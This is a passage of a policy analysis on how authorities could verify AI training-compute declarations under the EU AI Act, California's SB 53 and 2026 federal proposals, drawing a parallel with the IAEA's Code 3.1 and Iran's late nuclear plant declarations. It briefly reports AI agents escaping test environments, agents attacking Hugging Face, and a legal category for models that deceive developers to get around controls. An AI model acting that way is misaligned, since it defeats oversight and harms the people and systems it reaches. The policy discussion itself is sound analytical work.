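Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than a factor of 10 as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance. This standard is very forgiving, because a developer could report a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP as 9 × 10²⁴ and stay below the threshold while understating its compute by a factor of just over 3. If the authority obtained an accurate second estimate, the gap would be hard to explain as honest error but far too small to count as evidence under this standard. The authority would have to ask for the figures behind each estimate and check them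 for the source of the discrepancy.

A stricter standard would risk accusing honest developers. In an annex to its guidelines, the Commission estimates the compute of several small models. For an unnamed language model with one billion parameters, it uses the hardware-based method and calculates that 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, at an assumed 50% utilisation, give about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission does not give the number of tokens, but even with 36 trillion, the most it gives for any model on the list, the parameter-based formula would yield only 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third as much. A threefold gap does not prove that a report is false, because the chips may have been much less busy than the Commission assumed, or the developer may have used some of the hours for something other than ordinary training.

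Both standards are much looser than the 30% accuracy that the Commission expects from developers, so in practice it cannot check that accuracy by comparing estimates. This matters far more for a model just below the threshold than for one at 30 times the threshold.

A more serious weakness of the comparison, which the study acknowledges, is that both estimates come from the developer. A company that invented a consistent set of figures would pass. To make this harder, the authority could derive a third estimate from electricity use, which developers must already document. Colossus drew about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 16,384 chips running for 70 days would use about 41 gigawatt-hours, and much higher consumption would suggest more chips or a longer run than the developer had reported. The authority could also look for models that perform unusually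 well for their declared compute, although better training methods would produce the same pattern.

### Records from cloud providers

Many developers rent chips from companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. These companies already record how customers use the hardware, for billing and to monitor performance. Erben and colleagues suggest using these records to check a developer's figures without relying on the developer.

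The records could show both the type and the amount of computation. A customer that has tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks has probably trained a large model. The authority can then apply the hardware-based formula to the rental, which for 20,000 H100s at 40% utilisation gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. If the customer had not submitted a notification, the authority would have a reason to ask questions, but not proof. The figure is only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer might have used some of the chips to answer users' requests. More detailed measurements, such as the traffic between chips, could narrow the range.

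To find developers that had declared nothing, an authority could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering. It could then compare the notifications it had received with the resulting list of companies capable of training a model above the threshold.

The legal obstacles are greater than the technical ones. It is unclear whether the Commission can demand cloud companies' data under the AI Act. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or reach agreements with other governments, above all the United States. Cloud companies may also refuse in order to protect their customers' confidentiality. Erben and colleagues therefore consider a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud company for records to support its own declaration. This would help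 honest developers prove their figures but would not expose dishonest ones, since they would not request the records.

Even with full access, the records would be incomplete. A developer might split a run between several cloud companies, so that none of them sees all of it. Some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider, which makes the provider a much less independent source. Others own their clusters and have no outside provider. The study also mentions reports from employees, whom EU law already protects when they disclose breaches of the Act. An employee who knows about a run could report it wherever the chips were.

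### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could decide that a model posed systemic risk but could not punish a developer that failed to notify. Under the timetable in its guidelines, its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require developers to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

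If the Commission discovers a model above the threshold that the developer has not reported, it can designate the model as one with systemic risk and fine the developer. The developer's duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, even if the designation comes later.

A late notification would be harder to prove than a missing one. If the deadline runs from when the threshold is crossed, chip logs can show the date. If it runs from when the developer knows the threshold will be crossed, the Commission has to find out when the developer made the estimate or approved the plan, and the notification need not include either date. The Commission could ask for planning documents, budgets and chip contracts. A cloud company's record of when the developer reserved hardware would also help, because it would show that the developer had committed resources by that day.

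As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public record of an individual notification, a formal request for information about one, or a dispute over whether one was late. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list does not have to state when each developer notified the Commission, so outsiders could not use it to tell whether a notification was on time.

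## State laws, federal proposals and the dispute over the threshold

President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 ended the federal plan to collect declarations of large training runs, and state legislatures began regulating frontier developers. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar design. California's law requires reports about released models, internal use and accidents, but not about training runs that have yet to start. The New York and Illinois measures do not appear to require this either. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its recent models fell below the threshold in California's law, which raised doubts about the threshold.

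### When California hears from a developer

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has "initiated the training of" one and intends to use that much compute. The law therefore covers a developer from the first day of a qualifying run. On 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, that is about four weeks before the run crosses the threshold.

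The developer does not have to tell anyone about the run that day, however, because other events trigger the reporting duties. Some of these duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Event | What the developer provides | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training starts | Nothing | Nobody | – |
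| A large developer assesses the catastrophic risk of using its models internally | A summary of the assessment | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| The developer deploys a new or substantially modified model | A transparency report | The public | Before or at deployment |
| The developer discovers a critical safety incident | An incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days |
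| The incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Disclosure of the incident | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

The transparency report covers details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments. The report does not have to state the training compute, the dates of the training run or the cluster used, so officials cannot use it to check whether a developer has counted its compute correctly. A model needs no report if its developer counts just under 10²⁶ FLOP.

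Suppose a developer starts a 90-day training run on 10 March and releases the model on 1 September. The transparency report is due that day, 175 days after the run started and almost three months after it ended. A large developer that used the model internally over the summer might have sent the state a risk summary before then. If the developer keeps the model to itself, it never has to publish a transparency report, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to third parties.

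Under the revenue test, a laboratory that raised billions of dollars from investors but sold nothing would be a frontier developer, but not a large one. It would not have to send the internal-use summaries, even if it used its models only internally.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to implement safety protocols "before initiating training", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as the compromise that followed, which requires transparency rather than imposing regulatory control.

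*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53. New York's deadline for reporting a safety incident is much shorter, at 72 hours. Developers must also register with the state from November 2026, before the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, 2026). Officials will learn from registration which companies to watch, but not when one of them is about to train a model. There is no sign that Illinois requires such notice either.

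### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, he said that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that some took considerably less. He warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ on its own could miss capable models. Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵.

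A developer that has trained even one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer under SB 53, but the law requires transparency and incident reports only for its frontier models. If McCandlish's figures are right, California cannot require either report for most 2026 Claude models, however capable they are.

McCandlish also reportedly blamed the threshold for leaving the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents outside the rules. The law's definition of an incident is probably at least as much of an obstacle. CalMatters points out that it sets a high bar, covering deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised. The law's only other category is for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone may fit none of these,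 however much compute its developer used.

The disclosure is hard to check because McCandlish gave no total for any individual model and no full accounting method. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports a later clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. It is still unclear whether Anthropic counted the computation used to generate synthetic data, and how it treated models that share a pre-training run.

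"Most" is also imprecise, since a company that released ten models in a year could have four above the threshold and the statement would still be true. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He had earlier estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in 8-bit operations, for the initial training of the mid-sized Opus 4 models. After the disclosure, he halved his guess about the hardware, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Nesov, an informed outsider, had apparently overestimated the computing power used for models already on sale by a factor of at least three, and he found out only because the company volunteered the information.

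### How models improve without larger runs

Researchers can find better algorithms, which make the same amount of computation go further. They often express the gain as a multiplier on "effective" compute:

effective compute = multiplier × actual compute

Nesov guesses that the techniques that became available during 2026 make training about three times as efficient. A developer could then use 10²⁶ FLOP to match a model that needed 3 × 10²⁶ with earlier methods. A threshold meant to catch models of constant capability would have to fall by the same factor. If efficiency tripled every year, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁶ to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. At that rate, Anthropic's proposed tenfold reduction would make up for about two years of progress.

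Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at difficult work without a larger pre-training run. After pre-training, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program or solving a mathematical problem, and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely.

Evidence for this comes from an argument between two companies about what to measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers compare their models by how well they predict text that they have not seen. The measure is the average loss per token:

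L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.8 corresponds to 45%. Pachocki associates losses below 0.8 with the emergence of transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

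Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that this loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of OpenAI's models, which used Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
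| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on pre-training loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 scored much higher. This is persuasive evidence against using pre-training loss as the only measure. It is weaker evidence against a compute threshold, because SB 53 counts reinforcement learning towards the total and Kaplan's figures do not show how much compute that stage took. A developer that used a lot of compute for reinforcement learning could still cross 10²⁶ operations.

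Thresholds on training compute exclude the computation a model uses to answer users. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If the model first reasons for 100,000 tokens, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The longer reasoning may make the answer much better without changing the training compute. A company can also run many copies of a model at once, including to research better AI. McCandlish expects such research to speed up progress even if training runs do not grow much.

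The link between compute and capability may be weakening less steadily than this suggests. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from October 2025, reported an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 took less pre-training compute than its predecessor. It attributed the pause in growth to a chip shortage and more efficient ways to improve models, and Epoch AI's researchers expected larger runs to return. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing that nearly all of its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pre-training, but that pre-training has been improving again since GPT-5.3. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, fifteen times California's threshold. A compute threshold therefore still covers the largest runs but no longer reliably covers every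 model near the frontier.

### Repairing the threshold

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation, which would cost about $140 million at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more Claude models, and McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. Developers that sell in Europe already have to compare their models with the 10²⁵ figure.

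However, many start-ups can raise $14 million. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, made this his main objection to a bill Anthropic had drafted for Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning of 17 October that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

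Anthropic had tried to meet this concern in its June 2026 framework, which combines the 10²⁵ threshold with a financial test of company size, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A company meets the financial test if it has annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A start-up that spent $14 million on one training run would meet neither condition. If the bill keeps this test, Sacks's objection has little force today. His word "eventually" is harder to dismiss, since more companies will pass a fixed revenue figure as the industry grows.

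The spending alternative would also close the gap in SB 53 by covering a laboratory with large research costs and no revenue. Both financial tests suit an early declaration because a company can check its accounts before it trains anything. They are poor measures of how dangerous a particular training run is, but they only need to exclude small companies.

Lawmakers could instead consider the cost of the run. According to the California State Assembly, SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, based on average cloud prices when training began. This test would have exempted more runs as chips became cheaper, even though better algorithms are a reason to make the threshold stricter over time. On the assumptions above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs less than $100 million once renting an H100 costs less than about $1.44 per hour.

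Capability tests address the weakness of compute most directly. California's expert working group recommended in June 2025 that lawmakers consider a model's capabilities, number of commercial users and level of risk, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. Kaplan would combine general benchmarks with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, and auditors inside the companies. These would be better grounds than compute for deciding whether a company may release a model. But they come too late to trigger a declaration before training, as does the performance threshold that the Center for Data Innovation wanted. A developer can forecast test results, but an outsider would find the forecast much harder to check than the number of chips.

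SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria are sensible, and they favour compute over capability tests. However, the department can only make recommendations to the legislature, and it stopped accepting comments after 1 June 2026, six months before McCandlish's disclosure. It can still consider recent evidence, but a yearly review followed by a new bill is slow if efficiency triples in a year.

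Combining these repairs seems better than using any one alone. A law could use a lower compute threshold with a revenue-or-spending test to determine who has to declare a run beforehand, then use capability tests to determine what the developer has to do once there is a model to test.

### Proposals to act before training

Most federal measures and proposals of 2026 concern the release of models. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 appears to rely on voluntary review before release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei wanted the order to make testing mandatory. He argued this in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay which also called for the government to have the power to prevent or discourage the release of models with a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe.

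Another federal framework would require models to be tested by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises it because CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Whether testing was finished before release would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to meet its deadlines. A declaration before training would help, since CAISI could arrange for evaluators months before it received the model.

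The bill that Anthropic drafted does not seem to provide such notice. Baker Botts lists the bill's requirements as safety plans, tests, public reports on new models and reports to the Department of Commerce on major incidents. Registered outside evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge, and only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

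California's proposals would apply earlier in a model's development. Newsom ordered state agencies in September to recommend changes to the law, after AI agents escaped from test environments. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Newsom presented it two days later. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a requirement for independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". Licensed verifiers would pass unredacted findings to the state. To test a model during training, a verifier has to know that the run is taking place, so the state could learn of it months before release. The proposals include no duty to declare a run before it starts, so lawmakers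 would have to add one when they draft the bill.

The recommendations would also create a new kind of compute declaration. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, adds that the state could cap this amount. Such a rule would cover computation that training thresholds leave out, but it would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to distinguish a model doing AI research from the same model serving customers on the same chips. Another recommendation would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

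Amodei went further on 30 November, in an outline of possible legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, evaluators with "employee-like access", and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. This is the clearest attempt among the American proposals of 2026 to impose a duty before training. Whether it would work as a declaration depends on who receives the assessment, because the authority would learn nothing in time if the company only had to keep it on file.

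Independent auditors would help. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports Amodei's call for them but asks who would choose the auditors and who would judge whether an assessment was good enough. He expects that a company could satisfy the letter of the rule without being candid. He also observes that companies that already admit evaluators are giving them less than the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. An evaluator with incomplete access might still notice preparations for a large training run more easily than a flaw in a risk assessment, because the preparations occupy many chips and staff.

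Other bills before Congress include a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, sought by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, and a draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that thezvi, in *AI #172*, called serious but weak. Neither proposal is known to require developers to declare planned training runs. A ban would need a way to discover a forbidden project before it is finished, so its supporters would also have to settle the question of timing.

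A federal law could also stop the states from acting. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Under Amodei's November outline, federal law would mainly set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override California soon. He expects the state to move first, because its governor and legislature broadly agree and its Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. The legislature was due to return on 7 December 2026, and none of the recommendations had yet become law.

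## When a nuclear plant must be declared: Code 3.1 and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has tried both a late deadline for declarations and an early one. Before 1992, a state had to send the Agency the design of a new nuclear plant about six months before nuclear material arrived. In 1992 the Agency's Board of Governors, concerned about secret programmes, changed the deadline to when the state decides to build. Iran accepted the early deadline in 2003, renounced it in 2007 and again stopped applying it in 2021. It built or planned several plants over those years, so its record allows a fairly direct comparison of the two rules.

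### Agreements, arrangements and designs

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each of these states must also conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which lets inspectors check that none of its nuclear material goes into weapons. Iran's agreement entered into force on 15 May 1974. It leaves many practical details to a second document, the subsidiary arrangements. Code 3.1 of that document sets the deadline for giving the IAEA a plant's design information.

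Design information describes a plant's purpose, location and layout, and how nuclear material will move through it. Inspectors examine the documents, then visit the site to check that the plant matches them. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) gives two reasons for visiting during construction. Inspectors can make sure that the builders leave no hidden route for removing material, and they can prepare to inspect the plant once it is running.

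### From 180 days to the decision to build

Article 42 of Iran's agreement requires design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new facility. Code 3.1 sets the deadline, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) gives its original and modified versions. The original required the information "normally not later than 180 days" before the facility was due to first receive nuclear material. The modified version requires it as soon as the state decides to construct the facility or authorises its construction, whichever is earlier. The state must then send fuller information as it develops the design, builds the plant and prepares it for operation.

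Suppose a state decides on 1 January 2020 to build an enrichment plant, and plans to bring in the first uranium on 1 January 2025. Under the original code, the design information is due by 5 July 2024, four and a half years after the decision. Under the modified code, it is due at the start of 2020. The time for which the original code allows a state to say nothing is therefore:

permitted silence = time from decision to first nuclear material − 180 days

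The declaration is due 180 days before uranium enters the plant, so a plant that takes longer to build can stay secret for longer. The state also decides when the uranium enters, so it can postpone the declaration by delaying the uranium.

The Board changed the code because inspectors discovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, although Iraq had a safeguards agreement. Hibbs (2015) explains in *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards* that the Agency had until then relied almost entirely on accounting for the material that states declared. The Agency first made changes that its existing legal authority allowed, including requiring states to report designs earlier. Wider access to sites needed new authority, which the Agency sought from 1997 through a separate agreement called the Additional Protocol.

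Changing the code was quicker than renegotiating every safeguards agreement, but it left a weakness. The new deadline was part of the subsidiary arrangements, and Iran did not accept it for another eleven years.

### Natanz and the promise of 2003

In 2002 several governments told the IAEA that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need a few per cent, and weapons about 90%, so a plant that makes fuel can also bring a state much closer to a bomb. The plant became public knowledge in August 2002. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, saw the construction in February 2003.

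Hibbs credits the discovery to intelligence agencies, not to the IAEA's own work. The IAEA had never cited Iran for an infraction in the 29 years since the country's safeguards agreement took effect.

Iran had hidden an industrial-scale plant, but it had not clearly missed a deadline. The plant was unfinished, and Iran was still working under the original code, which did not require it to submit the design until 180 days before uranium was due to enter the plant.

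Other parts of the programme were much easier to call breaches than the plant at Natanz, the most alarming discovery. Iran admitted that it had converted uranium and tested centrifuges with uranium gas without telling the Agency. Its safeguards agreement required it to report this nuclear material regardless of Code 3.1's rules on buildings. In September 2005 the Board found that Iran's many breaches amounted to non-compliance, and in February 2006 it asked ElBaradei to report them to the UN Security Council.

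In a letter on 26 February 2003, Iran agreed to the modified code. From then on, it was supposed to declare any new plant when it decided to build it.

### The suspension of 2007 and Fordow

Four years later, in a letter of 29 March 2007, Iran announced that it would return to the 180-day rule. The IAEA's director general replied the next day, and in May he told the Board that neither party could suspend the arrangements without the other's consent.

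In April 2007, Iran argued that its return to the old code also meant inspectors no longer needed to visit the IR-40, a research reactor under construction at Arak. The IAEA's legal adviser rejected this argument. Code 3.1 sets when a state must submit a design, while Article 48 of the safeguards agreement gives inspectors a continuing right to check a design they already have.

Iran also withheld the design of a power reactor it planned at Darkhovin. The Agency asked for the design in December 2007 and received only preliminary information, in September 2009. Under the modified code this submission was late, even though it came more than a year before Iran intended to start building, in 2011.

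In the same month, Iran told the Agency about a second enrichment plant, Fordow, at a military base near Qom. *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* (Ford, 2009) summarises the IAEA's report of that November. Construction at the site had begun in 2002, apparently stopped in 2004, and resumed in 2006. Iran said that the site was one of several it had prepared for emergencies, and that it chose the site for enrichment only in the second half of 2007, because Natanz was under threat of military attack. Other governments, which had given the Agency details of the plant's design before its inspectors visited, said the design work began in 2006.

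The date of the decision matters because Iran sent its suspension letter between 2006 and late 2007. If Iran decided in 2006 to build an enrichment plant, it still accepted the modified code at the time and, by its own standards, should have declared the plant. If it decided in late 2007, it could claim that the 180-day rule applied again. The design work suggests the earlier date but does not prove it, since a government can commission drawings before it decides to build.

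The IAEA did not have to settle the question because it had never accepted the suspension. Even using Iran's own date, it could conclude that Iran's failure to declare the plant until September 2009 was inconsistent with the subsidiary arrangements. By Iran's date, the declaration was between 20 and 27 months late.

### The halt of 2021 and the IR-360

Iran seems to have resumed applying the modified code under the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which it accepted limits and extra monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. The IAEA dates the latest halt to 23 February 2021, when Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under that agreement.

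In June 2023, Iran's atomic energy organisation announced on its website that it had chosen sites for new power reactors and a new research reactor. That November, its head, Mohammad Eslami, spoke of excavating the main building of the planned IR-360 reactor "in the coming days". The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024) records that the Agency asked for preliminary designs of the new facilities and that Iran promised the information "in due time". By June 2026, the Agency had received no early design information for any of these reactors.

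Iranian officials spoke publicly about the IR-360, so the Agency knew about the reactor. Its main problem was that it lacked the drawings it would need to plan inspections and check the building during construction. A rule that only required early notice of a plant's existence would therefore achieve only part of what Code 3.1 does.

### The plant at Isfahan

On 12 June 2025, the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The Agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day and the Agency stopped its inspections. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. By the end of the month, the Agency had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president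 signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency.

In February 2026 the Agency tried again to examine the plant's design, offering to do so at the site or elsewhere, such as the atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran. Iran had answered an earlier request by stating that the plant had come under illegal military attack. On 28 February, the United States and Israel launched further attacks, and verification stopped again.

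By 13 November 2026, nobody from the Agency had seen the plant or its design. The Agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to a confidential IAEA report quoted in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by CNA. Diplomats believe the plant is in a network of tunnels at Isfahan. The Agency thinks the tunnels hold a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. That would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, by an IAEA yardstick, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

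Iran blames the attacks for the disruption. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reports that Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Reza Najafi, said holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect. In September he told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran has also tied the return of inspectors to an end of the American military threat.

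This argument is a serious reason not to send people into damaged tunnels during a conflict, but a much weaker reason to withhold drawings that inspectors could read in an office in Tehran. Iran did let inspectors into its Bushehr power station in June 2026, where they also examined updated design information for three reactor units.

The war stopped the inspection at Isfahan, but the late declaration left only one day for it. If Iran had declared the plant when it decided to build it, inspectors might have seen the site before the bombing. Iran has not told the Agency when it made that decision, so it is unclear how much time inspectors would have had.

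### Does the modified code bind Iran?

Iran says it has suspended the modified code and that the subsidiary arrangements now legally oblige it to follow the original one. The IAEA replies that Iran accepted the modified code in 2003 and cannot withdraw on its own, because Article 39 of the safeguards agreement requires both sides to agree to any change in the arrangements. In a letter of February 2024, the IAEA added that the 2015 nuclear deal had no legal effect on this obligation. In its resolution of 5 June 2024, the IAEA's Board called on Iran to implement the modified code, "which is a legal obligation for Iran".

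Scholars have also disputed the more basic question of whether subsidiary arrangements are legally binding. Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010) describes an exchange that followed the disclosure of Fordow. James Acton argued that the arrangements are in essence contracts between a state and the Agency, and therefore binding. Dan Joyner doubted that they carry any legal force. If Joyner is right, Iran could ignore either version of the code without breaking the law. Iran, however, calls the original code its legal obligation under the arrangements. It therefore accepts that they can bind it and disputes only whether it may return to their earlier wording, a position that Article 39 makes hard to defend.

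The seriousness of the breach is less clear. In March 2009, six months before Iran disclosed Fordow, the IAEA's legal adviser told the Board that Iran's conduct was "inconsistent" with the subsidiary arrangements, but he was reluctant to call it a breach of the safeguards agreement itself. Article 42 requires states to provide designs "as early as possible", and the Agency had accepted for some 22 years that the 180-day rule met this requirement, so it was difficult to argue that a state following the rule violated the article. He also noted that many states had no similar duty at the time, including more than 60 under an old standard text for countries with little nuclear material.

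He took a stricter view of Iran's refusal to let inspectors visit the IR-40, which he considered inconsistent with the safeguards agreement. In his view, blocking the check on a design Iran had already submitted was more serious than submitting other designs late.

The Agency has since used stronger language. In 2024 it described Iran's decision to stop implementing the modified code as contrary to Article 39 of the safeguards agreement as well as to the arrangements. This does not necessarily contradict the 2009 advice, because a state could meet the deadline in Article 42 and still violate Article 39. The legal adviser had asked whether information submitted 180 days ahead could satisfy Article 42, while the later argument concerns whether Iran may change the rules on its own.

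In September 2026 France, Germany, Britain and the United States complained that Iran was developing new facilities while failing to implement the code. The UK government published their statement as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The European Union made a similar appeal through its diplomatic service, the EEAS, and insisted that a state "cannot unilaterally" suspend the code. According to the IAEA, of the states with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, only Iran does not apply the code.

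Even a clear violation does not automatically lead to a penalty. Ford, a critic of the Agency's caution, argued in 2009 that the Agency's statute obliged the Board to report Iran's silence about Fordow and Darkhovin to the Security Council, but he expected that the Board would not do so. The legal adviser had told the Board that it could decide how to respond, because "non-compliance" has no special definition in the statute and triggers no compulsory action.

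The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. But according to The Straits Times, the underlying finding of non-compliance was based on unexplained uranium at undeclared sites, not on Code 3.1. Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any action in the Council.

### Secret construction without a missed deadline

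The table applies both versions of the code to the five plants, without deciding whether Iran was free to choose between them.

| Plant | How the IAEA learned of it | Original code | Modified code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Other governments, 2002 | Probably not yet due | Overdue, but Iran had not yet accepted this version |
| Darkhovin | Public statements by Iranian officials | On time, more than a year before construction | Late |
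| Fordow | Iran's declaration in September 2009, plus details from other governments | On time if no uranium was due before about March 2010 | 20 to 27 months late on Iran's own date |
| IR-360 | Public statements by Iranian officials, 2023 | Not due until 180 days before nuclear material arrives | Overdue since 2023 |
| Isfahan | Iran's declaration, 12 June 2025 | On time if no uranium was due before 9 December 2025 | Almost certainly late, since there was already a site to inspect |

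Under the original code, none of these plants was a clear violation. To establish one, an inspector would have to know when Iran intended to bring in nuclear material, and Iran could always name a later date. Before the deadline, Iran could lawfully build most of a plant in secret, admit to it when somebody found it, and truthfully say that the declaration was not yet due.

The modified code changes what inspectors have to prove. They cannot observe a government deciding to build a plant, but once construction has started, they know the decision has been made. If the Agency finds a half-built enrichment plant that the state has not declared, the state has missed its deadline, whatever its plans for the uranium.

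Satellite images are less useful when a state puts an existing site to a new use. They could show construction at Fordow from 2002, but not when Iran chose the site for enrichment. There is even less to photograph when a company switches an existing AI cluster to a new training run. California's SB 53 resembles the original Code 3.1 because a developer can finish a training run months before its first public report on the model is due.

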